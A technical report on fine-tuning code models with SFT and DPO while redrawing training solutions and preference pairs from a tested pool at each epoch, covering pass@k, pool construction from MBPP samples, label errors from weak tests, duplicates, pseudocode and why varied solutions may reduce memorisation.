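# Redrawing training pairs and solutions at each epoch to limit overfitting in code models

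## What is being trained, and what overfitting means here

A code model is a language model that writes programs. Developers first train it on a large body of text and code, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of programming problems. Because that set is small, fine-tuning usually goes over it several times, and each pass is called an epoch. The training examples can stay the same in every epoch (a static dataset), or the training software can pick new ones at the start of each epoch from a pool of tested solutions to the same problems. The second method, called redrawing, is meant to limit overfitting, a term that covers several kinds of damage.

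MBPP, a public collection of 974 short Python exercises, includes a problem that asks for a function to find whether an array of integers contains any duplicate element. One program compares every number with every later number in two nested loops. Another sorts the array and checks neighbours. A third turns the array into a set, which drops repeats, and compares the lengths. All three work, and *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) prints versions of each among its models' answers. Training lasted 30 epochs, so a model trains on this problem 30 times with or without redrawing. On a static dataset, the answer is the same each time, say the nested loops. With redrawing, each epoch uses a random pick from the working programs in the pool, so the model trains on up to 30 different answers (fewer if the pool is small or a program comes up twice).

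Gee and colleagues call the scheme "dynamic solution selection". It is a small part of their recipe, in which the model writes 100 solutions to each problem, software tests and times them, and they fine-tune the model on the results. The paper is mainly about code that is both correct and fast.

### Problems, tests and samples

In this report, a problem is a short task description with a few unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its output with the right answer. A solution counts as working if it passes the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

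Models write programs one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Gee and colleagues sampled at 0.6 to balance correctness and variety in the programs.

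### The two training losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given solutions. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ a working solution, $D$ the set of training examples and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ when prompted with $x$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

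Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a toy program. Their product is 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is 0.85 and the loss is 0.17. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, raising this program's probability lowers that of other programs, both those that work and those that fail.

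Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen solution is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. For code, the chosen solution might pass tests that the rejected one fails, or run faster. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The parameter $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the reference, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gain $g(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of solution $y$ relative to the reference model. The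 margin $m$ is the scaled difference between the two gains, and it measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen solution over the rejected one than the reference model does.

Before the first update the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the working program and cuts that of the failing one to a quarter, the margin becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ¼) = 0.208 and the loss drops to 0.595. The margin and the loss depend only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so they would be the same if the working program's probability had halved and the failing one's had fallen to a sixteenth.

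The size of each update also depends on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.45 in the example above and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. A pair that the model already separates widely contributes little to the update when it is repeated.

Their derivation assumes a static dataset of comparisons. Redrawing changes which examples make up $D$ from one epoch to the next but leaves both formulas the same. Some developers use the two losses in sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Gee and colleagues instead treated SFT and DPO as alternatives and applied each directly to a pretrained model.

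### What pass@1 and pass@100 measure

Neither loss measures whether the model's own programs run. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes the tests. If a single sample passes with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, averaged over the problems in the benchmark.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is 36% and pass@100 is 80%, because 100 tries are practically certain to solve the two easier problems and have a 39% chance of solving the hard one. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a single answer is, while pass@100 depends mostly on whether the model can still find a working program for the hard problems. Raising the middle problem's probability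 from 0.17 to 0.9 would hardly change pass@100, and lowering the hard problem's from 0.005 to zero would hardly change pass@1.

Since $p$ is unknown in practice, researchers draw $n$ programs, count the $c$ that work, and estimate pass@$k$ as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one working program. If two of five samples work, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. Gee and colleagues drew exactly 100, so their pass@100 for any one problem is either 0 or 1, and a single program that works by chance can change it from 0 to 1.

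Temperature also affects the comparison. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when only one of the 100 has to work.

### Four things called overfitting

Gee and colleagues write that redrawing "reduces overfitting by presenting prompts with multiple completions," but they don't define overfitting. The term can mean that the loss on held-out examples rises, that the model reproduces its training solutions, that it does worse on new problems, or that its outputs become less varied. These often occur together, but not always.

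Held-out loss is the same loss used in training, computed on examples the model was not trained on. The textbook sign of overfitting is that held-out loss rises while training loss keeps falling. This sign is less reliable for programs because the loss measures only how probable the model finds one particular text. If a model becomes more likely to use sets than nested loops, its loss on a held-out nested-loop solution will rise, but it may still solve the problem every time.

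Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that accuracy can improve substantially while held-out loss rises. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long written-out reasoning and held the number of updates at 51,200. One epoch on 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17.2% on three maths and science tests, while 32 epochs on 1,600 examples gave 38.8%. After the 32 epochs, the model's top prediction matched essentially every training token in the sample they checked, and held-out loss had risen substantially. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers, since models completed only 24% of them after one epoch and 89% after 32. Unfinished answers are probably less of a problem for a ten-line function, so the result is weak evidence that repetition helps code models, but it is good evidence that a rising held-out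 loss need not mean worse answers.

Memorisation, the reproduction of particular training solutions, needs a separate test. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models for six epochs, prompted them with the first 50 tokens of a training snippet and compared the continuation with the next 50. They counted an identical continuation as exact memorisation and one that scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU as fuzzy memorisation. CodeBLEU measures similarity in syntax and data flow as well as wording. The models were more likely to memorise snippets that appeared more often in the training data, and the set of memorised snippets stabilised over the epochs.

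They also excluded anything that the pretrained model could already complete. The same control is essential when a pool includes the model's own samples, because a model that writes the set-based duplicate check after training may well have written it before. Memorisation is not always harmful, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that it may be necessary for generalising well.

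Most users would care most about worse performance on new problems, which appeared in the same experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its average accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% at 128, while its accuracy on training tokens rose from 96.1% to 100%. Because the training budget was fixed, the longer run also had only 400 distinct examples instead of 6,400, so the two runs differed in more than repetition.

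Loss of variety can hide behind an improving pass@1. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer competition maths problems directly, without written reasoning, and measured its success on new problems after each epoch:

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
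| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

This can happen only across two or more problems, because on a single problem any rise in $p$ raises pass@k for every $k$. Their example compares a model that is always right on one problem and always wrong on another with a model that succeeds 10% of the time on both. The first model scores 50% however many samples it draws, while the second scores 10% at pass@1 and more than 99.9% at pass@100. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) observed the corresponding change in a real model, where SFT raised the average success rate on maths problems and spread the rates for individual problems further apart.

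Code models show a milder version of this pattern. When Gee and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder-1B with SFT on its fastest working solutions, pass@1 on MBPP rose from 11.8% to 17.9% and pass@100 fell from 49.8% to 47.6%. For CodeLlama-13B on HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 30.0% and pass@100 fell from 87.2% to 85.4%, a difference of three problems. CodeLlama-7B gained on both measures on HumanEval. All these runs used redrawing, so redrawing does not reliably prevent the pattern.

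Researchers disagree about how general this pattern is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in models trained with reinforcement learning, where gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@k. However, it tested only $k$ = 5 and 10, and the steep declines in the table above occur at much larger $k$.

Variety can also fall without lowering pass@100. The formula depends only on the chance that a sample works, so a model that writes the same working program in 50 of 100 samples scores the same as one that writes 50 different working programs. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small model on school maths. With one method, the wording of correct solutions was about 15% less varied than with the other, but pass@32 was about 97% for both.

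Some of the fall in output variety comes from models making fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of all sampled outputs and then of the correct ones alone. On MBPP, 38% of the decline from the pretrained model persisted among correct programs, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval. For redrawing, a fall in overall variety therefore means little unless the variety of correct programs is measured separately.

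### Why code suits redrawing

Redrawing solutions at each epoch requires many good answers to the same prompt and an easy way to recognise them, and programming provides both. Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave up scoring programs by their resemblance to a reference solution partly because the space of equivalent programs is large and complex. Those many equivalent programs can also supply the pool from which solutions are redrawn.

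Tests reduce the labelling needed to build preference pairs. In the original DPO procedure, people compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, so every new pair needs another judgement. Tests label each program separately, and any working program can then be paired with any failing one. If 40 of 100 sampled programs work and 60 fail, the 100 test results yield 2,400 possible preference pairs.

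Those verdicts can be wrong if the tests miss a bug. Another MBPP problem is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Gee and colleagues print one answer, from a model before fine-tuning, that removes the first two occurrences instead. Given "banana" and the letter a, it returns "bnna" rather than "bnan". But it is correct whenever the character occurs exactly twice, so if the tests contain only such strings, the program enters the pool marked as working.

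## Building a pool of solutions and drawing from it each epoch

Redrawing requires a pool of tested solutions before training starts. Gee and colleagues built their pools from MBPP, using 384 problems for training and 90 for validation, with a separate pool for each of four pretrained models: StarCoder 1B and 3B, and CodeLlama 7B and 13B.

### Sampling, testing and timing

Each model wrote 100 solutions per training problem at temperature 0.6, for a total of 38,400 programs, and an interpreter tested them all. To rank working programs by speed, Gee and colleagues also ran each program 50 times and computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. They accepted the measurement if the coefficient was at most 0.1 and otherwise repeated the 50 runs, up to 1,000 times. They repeated this procedure in five separate processes and averaged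 the results. That makes at least 250 runs per program, or 9.6 million for one model's training problems. A developer who cares only about correctness can skip the timing and run each program once.

If a program's timing never settles, the procedure marks the program as failing, even if its answers are right. DPO could then train the model against a correct program. This is probably rare, since the reported variation was around 0.01, but it is easy to avoid. *SkelDPO* (Yu and Lyu, 2026), a method for training models to write faster programs, set a stricter limit of 0.01 and excluded programs with unstable timings.

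### Which problems drop out

Gee and colleagues kept a problem only if its pool held at least two working solutions and one failing solution. The pass@100 scores that they report for the sampling stage show how many problems had no working solution at all:

| Model | Problems kept (of 384) | Dropped, no working solution | Dropped, other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 183 | 172 | 29 |
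| StarCoder-3B | 211 | 147 | 26 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 250 | 115 | 19 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 261 | 109 | 14 |

The problems in the last column had either a single working solution or no failing one. Most of the lost problems are therefore those the model solves least often, and the weakest model loses more than half of its training set. Extra sampling recovers some of them. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, 100 samples have a 9% chance of including at least two working programs, and 400 samples have a 59% chance.

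Redrawing cannot make up for missing problems, because it only varies the solutions to the problems that remain. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reran the Code-Optimise recipe on eight other models. MBPP scores rose for seven of them, but HumanEval scores rose for only two, fell for four and stayed the same for two. Some of these changes amount to only a few problems, and all four models in the original Code-Optimise experiments gained on HumanEval with DPO. Still, mixed results on HumanEval are unsurprising when every training problem comes from MBPP.

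### Whose solutions to store

A pool can hold the model's own solutions (on-policy data) or solutions from other models (off-policy data). Strictly, on-policy data comes from the current model, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also describes a version that takes less compute, in which developers generate one batch before training begins. Gee and colleagues' pool is such a batch. Its solutions become less typical of the model's output as training proceeds, and keeping the pool current would require generating new ones during training.

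Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the choice by swapping data between two models. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one random pair of a working and a failing solution for each problem and kept it fixed, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs or on the other's:

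| Model and benchmark | Before DPO | Own pairs | Other model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, HumanEval | 82.9% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, MBPP | 78.3% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, HumanEval | 76.8% | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MBPP | 74.3% | 76.5% | 73.5% |

The model's own pairs won every time, but by small margins. The 1.8-point gap for CodeQwen on HumanEval is three problems.

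In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) found an effect in the same direction with more sources of data. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single solutions labelled good or bad, and took off-policy solutions from four models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. Training DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct on its own solutions raised its average score over HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both from 71.8% to 76.2%, while training on other models' solutions raised it to between 74.0% and 76.0%. Of these other models, the smallest supplied the most useful solutions and the largest the least useful, so a stronger model did not provide a better pool. They also made failing solutions by inserting bugs into the model's own working programs, for example by swapping arguments or shifting a loop by one. Training with those as negatives left all four models that they tested worse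 than before.

Results outside of code testing are more mixed. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO by 7 points on coding and 5.7 on maths, measured by how often a judge preferred the answers, but lost by about 3 points on creative writing and recommendations. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that Mistral, a base model, learned general chat better from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, whereas instruction-tuned models did better with their own. StarCoder-1B is also a base model, and a weak one, so it might gain from another model's solutions to the 172 problems it cannot solve, though none of these experiments tested that.

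### Weak tests and wrong labels

Tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. The best recent measurements come from harder tasks than MBPP. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, and confirmed every suspected error by running code. In one sample of 512 tasks, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong.

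The rates are probably lower for short functions with a complete description, but the audit still matters for judging the filter. Some problems without a working solution may be no harder than the rest but have faulty tests, so dropping them also removes bad labels. The filter doesn't remove wrong programs that pass the tests, which the audit found at every level of difficulty.

Developers who lack tests often ask a model to write them, which adds another source of error. When GPT-4 wrote both tests and a reference solution for *PLUM*, the two agreed in only 42% to 64% of cases, depending on the set of problems, and the researchers discarded the rest. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 machine-written solutions that had to pass one, two, three or four machine-written tests. Going from one test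 to two raised average pass@1 by about 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems, partly because faulty tests rejected good programs. With the same amount of training data, better-designed tests aimed at edge cases raised the score by about 3 points.

Wrong labels do more harm when there are more of them. In the *CodeDPO* experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 31.5% on HumanEval before DPO. After DPO on pairs chosen at random, without regard to tests, it scored 21.3%. It scored 34.8% when the pairs were labelled by whether a program passed all the machine-written tests, and 42.1% when they were labelled by a score that gave reliable tests more weight.

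The evidence from reinforcement learning, which also rewards programs for passing tests, is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy fell suddenly partway through training after problems with weak tests were added. In the SWE-Gym audit, new tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model, but replacing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

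Redrawing spreads label errors across more problems without changing the expected number of bad training examples. Suppose that each of StarCoder-1B's 183 problems has 14 solutions marked as working, one of which is wrong. On a static dataset, the model would train on the wrong solution in all 30 epochs for about 13 problems, and never for the rest. With redrawing, it would train on the wrong solution at least once for about 163 problems, and a little over twice per problem when averaged over all 183. This should make it harder for the model to memorise any one wrong answer, but no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect.

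### Duplicates

A model that samples 100 short programs will produce duplicates. Suppose a problem has 14 working solutions, of which eight are identical and the other six all differ. A random draw each epoch then picks the repeated program 57% of the time, or in about 17 of 30 epochs. Removing exact duplicates leaves seven programs, each drawn about four times over the 30 epochs.

Keeping duplicates is defensible, since the draws then reflect how often the model produces each solution, and training changes the model less. But removing them makes more sense if the purpose of redrawing is variety. Programs that differ only in comments or variable names are nearly as repetitive, and software can catch many of these by deleting comments and renaming variables in a standard order before comparing. Sampling at a higher temperature also produces fewer repeats, but more failures. *PLUM* used a temperature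 of 1.0 and *CodeDPO* used 1.5.

Gee and colleagues' paper describes no step for removing duplicates, but it reports 15,472 solutions for StarCoder-1B's 183 surviving problems, whereas 100 per problem would make 18,300. The other three models show similar gaps, with 83 to 85 solutions per problem. Removing exact duplicates or applying some other filter could explain the gaps. Their code and data are in a public repository of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, and anyone who reuses the pipeline should check there before assuming that the draws are from distinct programs.

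### Pairing by correctness, speed or both

SFT needs only working solutions. Gee and colleagues trained one version on all of them and another on the fastest 25%. For DPO, they tried pairing working solutions with failing ones, pairing fast solutions with slow ones, and mixing both kinds of pair.

The number of pairs available to redraw depends on the kind of pair. With 14 working and 86 failing solutions, there are 14 × 86 = 1,204 pass/fail pairs but only 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 speed pairs, because both programs in a speed pair have to work. A problem with two working solutions has only one speed pair, so redrawing always returns the same one. If pairs were drawn at random from all 1,295, only 7% of draws would be speed pairs. A developer who wants an even mixture can choose the kind of pair first and then draw a pair of that kind.

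Small differences in running time are often noise, so some methods leave out pairs that are too close. *CodeDPO* dropped pairs whose scores were nearly equal. Yu and Lyu required at least ten correct solutions per problem and contrasted the fastest five with the slowest five. Such rules give cleaner labels but smaller pools. Pairing five fast solutions with five slow ones, for example, allows 25 pairs per problem.

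In Gee and colleagues' results, the three kinds of pair never differed by more than 1.9 points of pass@1 for the same model and benchmark. StarCoder-1B rose from 11.8% to 17.1% on MBPP with speed pairs, in which both programs are correct, and to 16.9% with pass/fail pairs. This suggests that much of the gain came from something other than learning to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Tidier output is one possible cause, since Gee and colleagues observed that the DPO models more often wrote just the function, without extra calls and comments. Pass/fail pairs did best overall on HumanEval, and speed pairs cut running times by up to 6% on MBPP.

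The choice of failing solutions also matters. *PLUM* removed programs that had syntax errors or did not run, so the remaining failures were plausible programs with faulty logic. When it used only programs that did not run as the rejected examples, the models usually did worse than with ordinary failures, and some did worse than without preference training.

### The redraw

Once the pool is ready, the pseudocode below redraws from it at each epoch. `working` and `failing` hold the stored solutions for each problem that passed the filter.

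```
function draw_sft(problem, rng):
    y = rng.choice(working[problem])
    return (problem, y)

function draw_dpo(problem, rng):
    y_chosen   = rng.choice(working[problem])
    y_rejected = rng.choice(failing[problem])
    return (problem, y_chosen, y_rejected)

for epoch in 1 to 30:
    rng = new_generator(run_seed, epoch)
    examples = [draw(p, rng) for p in problems]   # draw_sft or draw_dpo
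    rng.shuffle(examples)
    train_one_pass(model, examples)
    record_validation_loss(model, fixed_validation_examples)

keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss
```

Drawing the passing and failing solutions separately gives every pass/fail pair the same chance of being picked. For speed pairs, the software would draw two different working solutions and mark the faster one as chosen. For a static dataset, it would draw the examples once, before the training loop. Gee and colleagues built their static comparison this way, assigning random pairs at the start.

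They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which rose over the first 10% of training and then fell linearly. They limited each example to 2,048 tokens and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. StarCoder-1B trained on 5,490 examples over 30 epochs, regardless of how many solutions the pool contained.

### How much of the pool 30 draws cover

If a problem has $n$ possible examples and each epoch draws one at random, the expected number of different examples after $E$ epochs is

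$$n\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{E}\right)$$

because each example has a chance of $(1-1/n)^E$ of never coming up. A problem with 14 working and 86 failing solutions matches StarCoder-1B's average success rate of 14% on the training problems. Over 30 epochs, the draws would include about 12.5 of the 14 working solutions, 25.4 of the 86 failing ones and 29.6 different pairs. Almost every pair is therefore new, but each working solution still appears about twice.

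With two working and 98 failing solutions, the 30 draws would produce about 27.9 different pairs. But each working solution would appear about 15 times, so the number of different pairs is a poor measure of variety among the chosen solutions. On this problem, SFT would train on one of the same two programs, picked at random, each epoch.

Drawing without replacement covers a small pool more evenly. The software shuffles the working solutions, goes through them in order and reshuffles at the end. All 14 then appear within 14 epochs, and each appears two or three times in 30. Gee and colleagues refer to selecting "unique pairs" at each epoch, which may mean that they avoided repeats, but they describe the method only as a random choice.

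### Four schedules for the same pool

One redrawn example per problem is only one way to use a pool. The developer could also fix one example for the whole run, train on every example in every epoch, or shuffle the examples from all problems into a single list and work through it until the budget runs out. The table compares them for a tiny training set of two problems, one with 14 working solutions (1,204 pairs) and one with two (196 pairs):

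| Schedule | Training examples used | Different pairs seen | Share spent on the 14-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair per problem, 30 epochs | 60 | 2 | 50% |
| One redrawn pair per problem, 30 epochs | 60 | about 57.5 | 50% |
| All pairs in every epoch, 30 epochs | 42,000 | 1,400 | 86% |
| All pairs shuffled, stopped after 60 | 60 | 60 | about 86% |

Training on fixed pairs takes the same compute as training on redrawn pairs. Training on all pairs in every epoch takes 700 times as much compute here and still repeats each pair 30 times. The shuffled list takes the same compute as redrawing and avoids repeats altogether, but it uses most of that compute on problems with many pairs.

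All of these except the fixed schedule minimise, on average, a loss of the form

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{e\in P_i}\ell_\theta(e)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of possible examples for problem $i$, $\ell_\theta(e)$ is the SFT or DPO loss on one example, and $w_i$ is the problem's share of the training. Redrawing gives each of the $N$ problems a share of $1/N$. The other two give each problem a share proportional to $|P_i|$. A fixed schedule replaces the inner average with the loss on a single example, so the model can lower its loss by learning that example in particular.

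Thirty epochs of redrawing are therefore close to one pass over a dataset 30 times as large, in which every problem has equal weight. For StarCoder-1B, that dataset would have 5,490 pairs. The approximation is better for problems with larger pools, since a problem with only two working solutions repeats each one about 15 times. Only the solutions vary, so the model still trains on the same 183 problem descriptions 30 times each.

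Equal weight matters for SFT because a shuffled list gives a problem with 90 working solutions 45 times the weight of a problem with two, so training concentrates on problems the model can already solve. For pass/fail pairs, the weight is highest for problems with an even split of passing and failing solutions, which have 2,500 pairs, and falls for both very easy and very hard ones. A developer can correct for this by scaling each example's loss by $1/|P_i|$, but redrawing gives the same balance without scaling. Gee and colleagues compared only fixed and redrawn examples.

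### Seeds, reference probabilities and validation pairs

The pseudocode creates a new random generator from the run's seed and the epoch number, so a run that crashes in epoch 17 can resume with the same examples it would have used without the crash. If several processors each prepare part of the data, they need to share these draws. Saving the identifiers of the drawn solutions lets a developer check later which programs the model trained on and how often. A common mistake is to put the random choice inside a preprocessing step whose results the training library caches. The choice then happens only once, and the run uses a static dataset without any error message.

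Because DPO's reference model is frozen, the software can compute the model's probability for each solution once and store it, which frees the memory that the model would occupy during training. Each pair needs only the numbers for its two solutions, so the software should store one number per solution. The example problem then needs 100 numbers instead of two for each of its 1,204 pairs.

For a pool of this size, scoring every solution takes more computation than scoring solutions as they are drawn. StarCoder-1B's pool has 15,472 solutions, while 30 epochs with 183 pairs use 10,980, counting repeats. If the seeds are fixed, the software can reduce the computation further by working out all 30 draws in advance and scoring only the solutions they include, about 38 of 100 for the example problem. Scoring the whole pool makes sense if several runs will share it.

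Validation examples should stay the same throughout training. StarCoder-1B had only 40 validation problems left after filtering. If the losses for different pairs of the same problem have a standard deviation of 0.1, redrawing those 40 pairs would make the average loss vary by about 0.016 from epoch to epoch even if the model did not change. Choosing the lowest of 30 such values would partly depend on which pairs happened to be drawn. Gee and colleagues do not specify whether their validation pairs were fixed. Using several fixed pairs per validation problem would reduce the dependence on any one pair, and it takes little compute because validation does not update the model.

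## Why several solutions per problem could reduce memorisation

Redrawing does not change the SFT and DPO loss functions, so any effect on memorisation must come from how those losses behave on varied examples. Extra solutions change which probabilities best fit the data in SFT, whereas in DPO they mainly change the size of the updates, and the best fit remains extreme.

### The lowest loss SFT can reach

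Suppose a static dataset contains only the nested-loop solution to the duplicate-element problem. If the model writes exactly that program with probability $p$, the SFT loss on the problem is $-\ln p$, which reaches its minimum of zero only at $p = 1$. At that point every other program has probability zero, including the equally correct one that uses a set. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, give this as the reason training on one reference solution per problem easily leads to overfitting.

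If the training data contain $k$ solutions equally often, the average loss on the problem is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i \;=\; \ln k + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ and $u$ gives each of the $k$ solutions probability $1/k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The best fit therefore spreads the probability evenly over the $k$ solutions, and the loss cannot fall below $\ln k$.

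For a problem with 14 working solutions, the minimum is ln 14, or 2.64 nats per program (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For a 60-token program, that is 0.044 nats per token, barely above zero.

A model could reach this low minimum by memorising the solutions. If it had memorised all 14 programs, it would predict most tokens with certainty, except where the programs diverge, for example at whether the first line begins with `for` or `return`. Fourteen different programs have at most 13 such points. If each of StarCoder-1B's 183 problems had 14 solutions of 60 tokens, the pool would contain about 154,000 tokens, which is little text for a model with a billion parameters to store. A model may therefore have memorised everything it trained on whether its loss settles at 0.044 per token in a redrawn run or falls to zero in a static run.

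Duplicate solutions lower the minimum possible loss further, to 1.45 nats if eight of the 14 solutions are identical. Ni and colleagues removed programs that differed from a stored one only in white space, comments or trivial steps, because in preliminary experiments performance became much worse when such variants stayed in the training data.

### Fewer repeats of each program

Redrawing is more likely to help by reducing repetition, since the model trains on each of 14 solutions about twice instead of training on a single one 30 times.

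Some of what the model learns from a program applies to every working solution, such as returning true or false, and some applies only to that program, such as a variable name. Suppose each update moves the model one unit in a direction common to all the solutions and one unit in a direction specific to the solution drawn, with the specific directions at right angles to one another. After 30 updates on a fixed program, the model has moved 30 units in both directions. If the program is instead redrawn from a pool of 14 solutions at each update, the model still moves 30 units in the common direction, but the specific moves add up to only about 9.6 units because they point in different directions. With a pool of two solutions they add up to 21.6, so a small pool helps much less. Real updates shrink as the model fits a program, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

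Ni and colleagues found support for the prediction about variety when they fine-tuned GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters to solve school maths problems by writing short Python programs. During training, each model kept sampling new programs, and a buffer stored those that were correct, or correct up to some step. The model then trained on everything in the buffer for each problem. Redrawing uses one solution at a time instead, but both methods give all of a problem's solutions equal weight.

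On one set of problems, the buffers held an average of about 3.3 full or partial solutions per problem. Compared with training on the reference solution alone, pass@100 for the larger model rose from 35.5% to 44.5%, and the share of unique programs among 100 samples rose from 20.8% to 30.5%. Pass@1 did not improve, which Ni and colleagues expected because training on several targets makes the samples more varied without improving the most likely one.

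They also tried a loss based on the total probability of the stored solutions, $-\ln \sum_i p_i$. This loss is zero when the total is one, even if a single program has all the probability, and its gradient gives the most weight to the solution that is already most likely. It performed worst of the losses they compared. Redrawing solutions with equal chances avoids this bias, because selection does not depend on the probability the model already assigns to each solution.

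### How DPO weights repeated and new pairs

The derivative of DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues report:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the chosen solution and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. The last column of the table shows how much the ratio of the chosen solution's probability to the rejected one's has grown since the start of training, for $\beta = 0.1$:

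| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Growth in the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 490 million |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The ratios are very large because the changes in token probability multiply across each program. For two 60-token programs, a margin of 2 requires each token of the chosen program to become about 18% more probable on average, and each token of the rejected one about 15% less probable.

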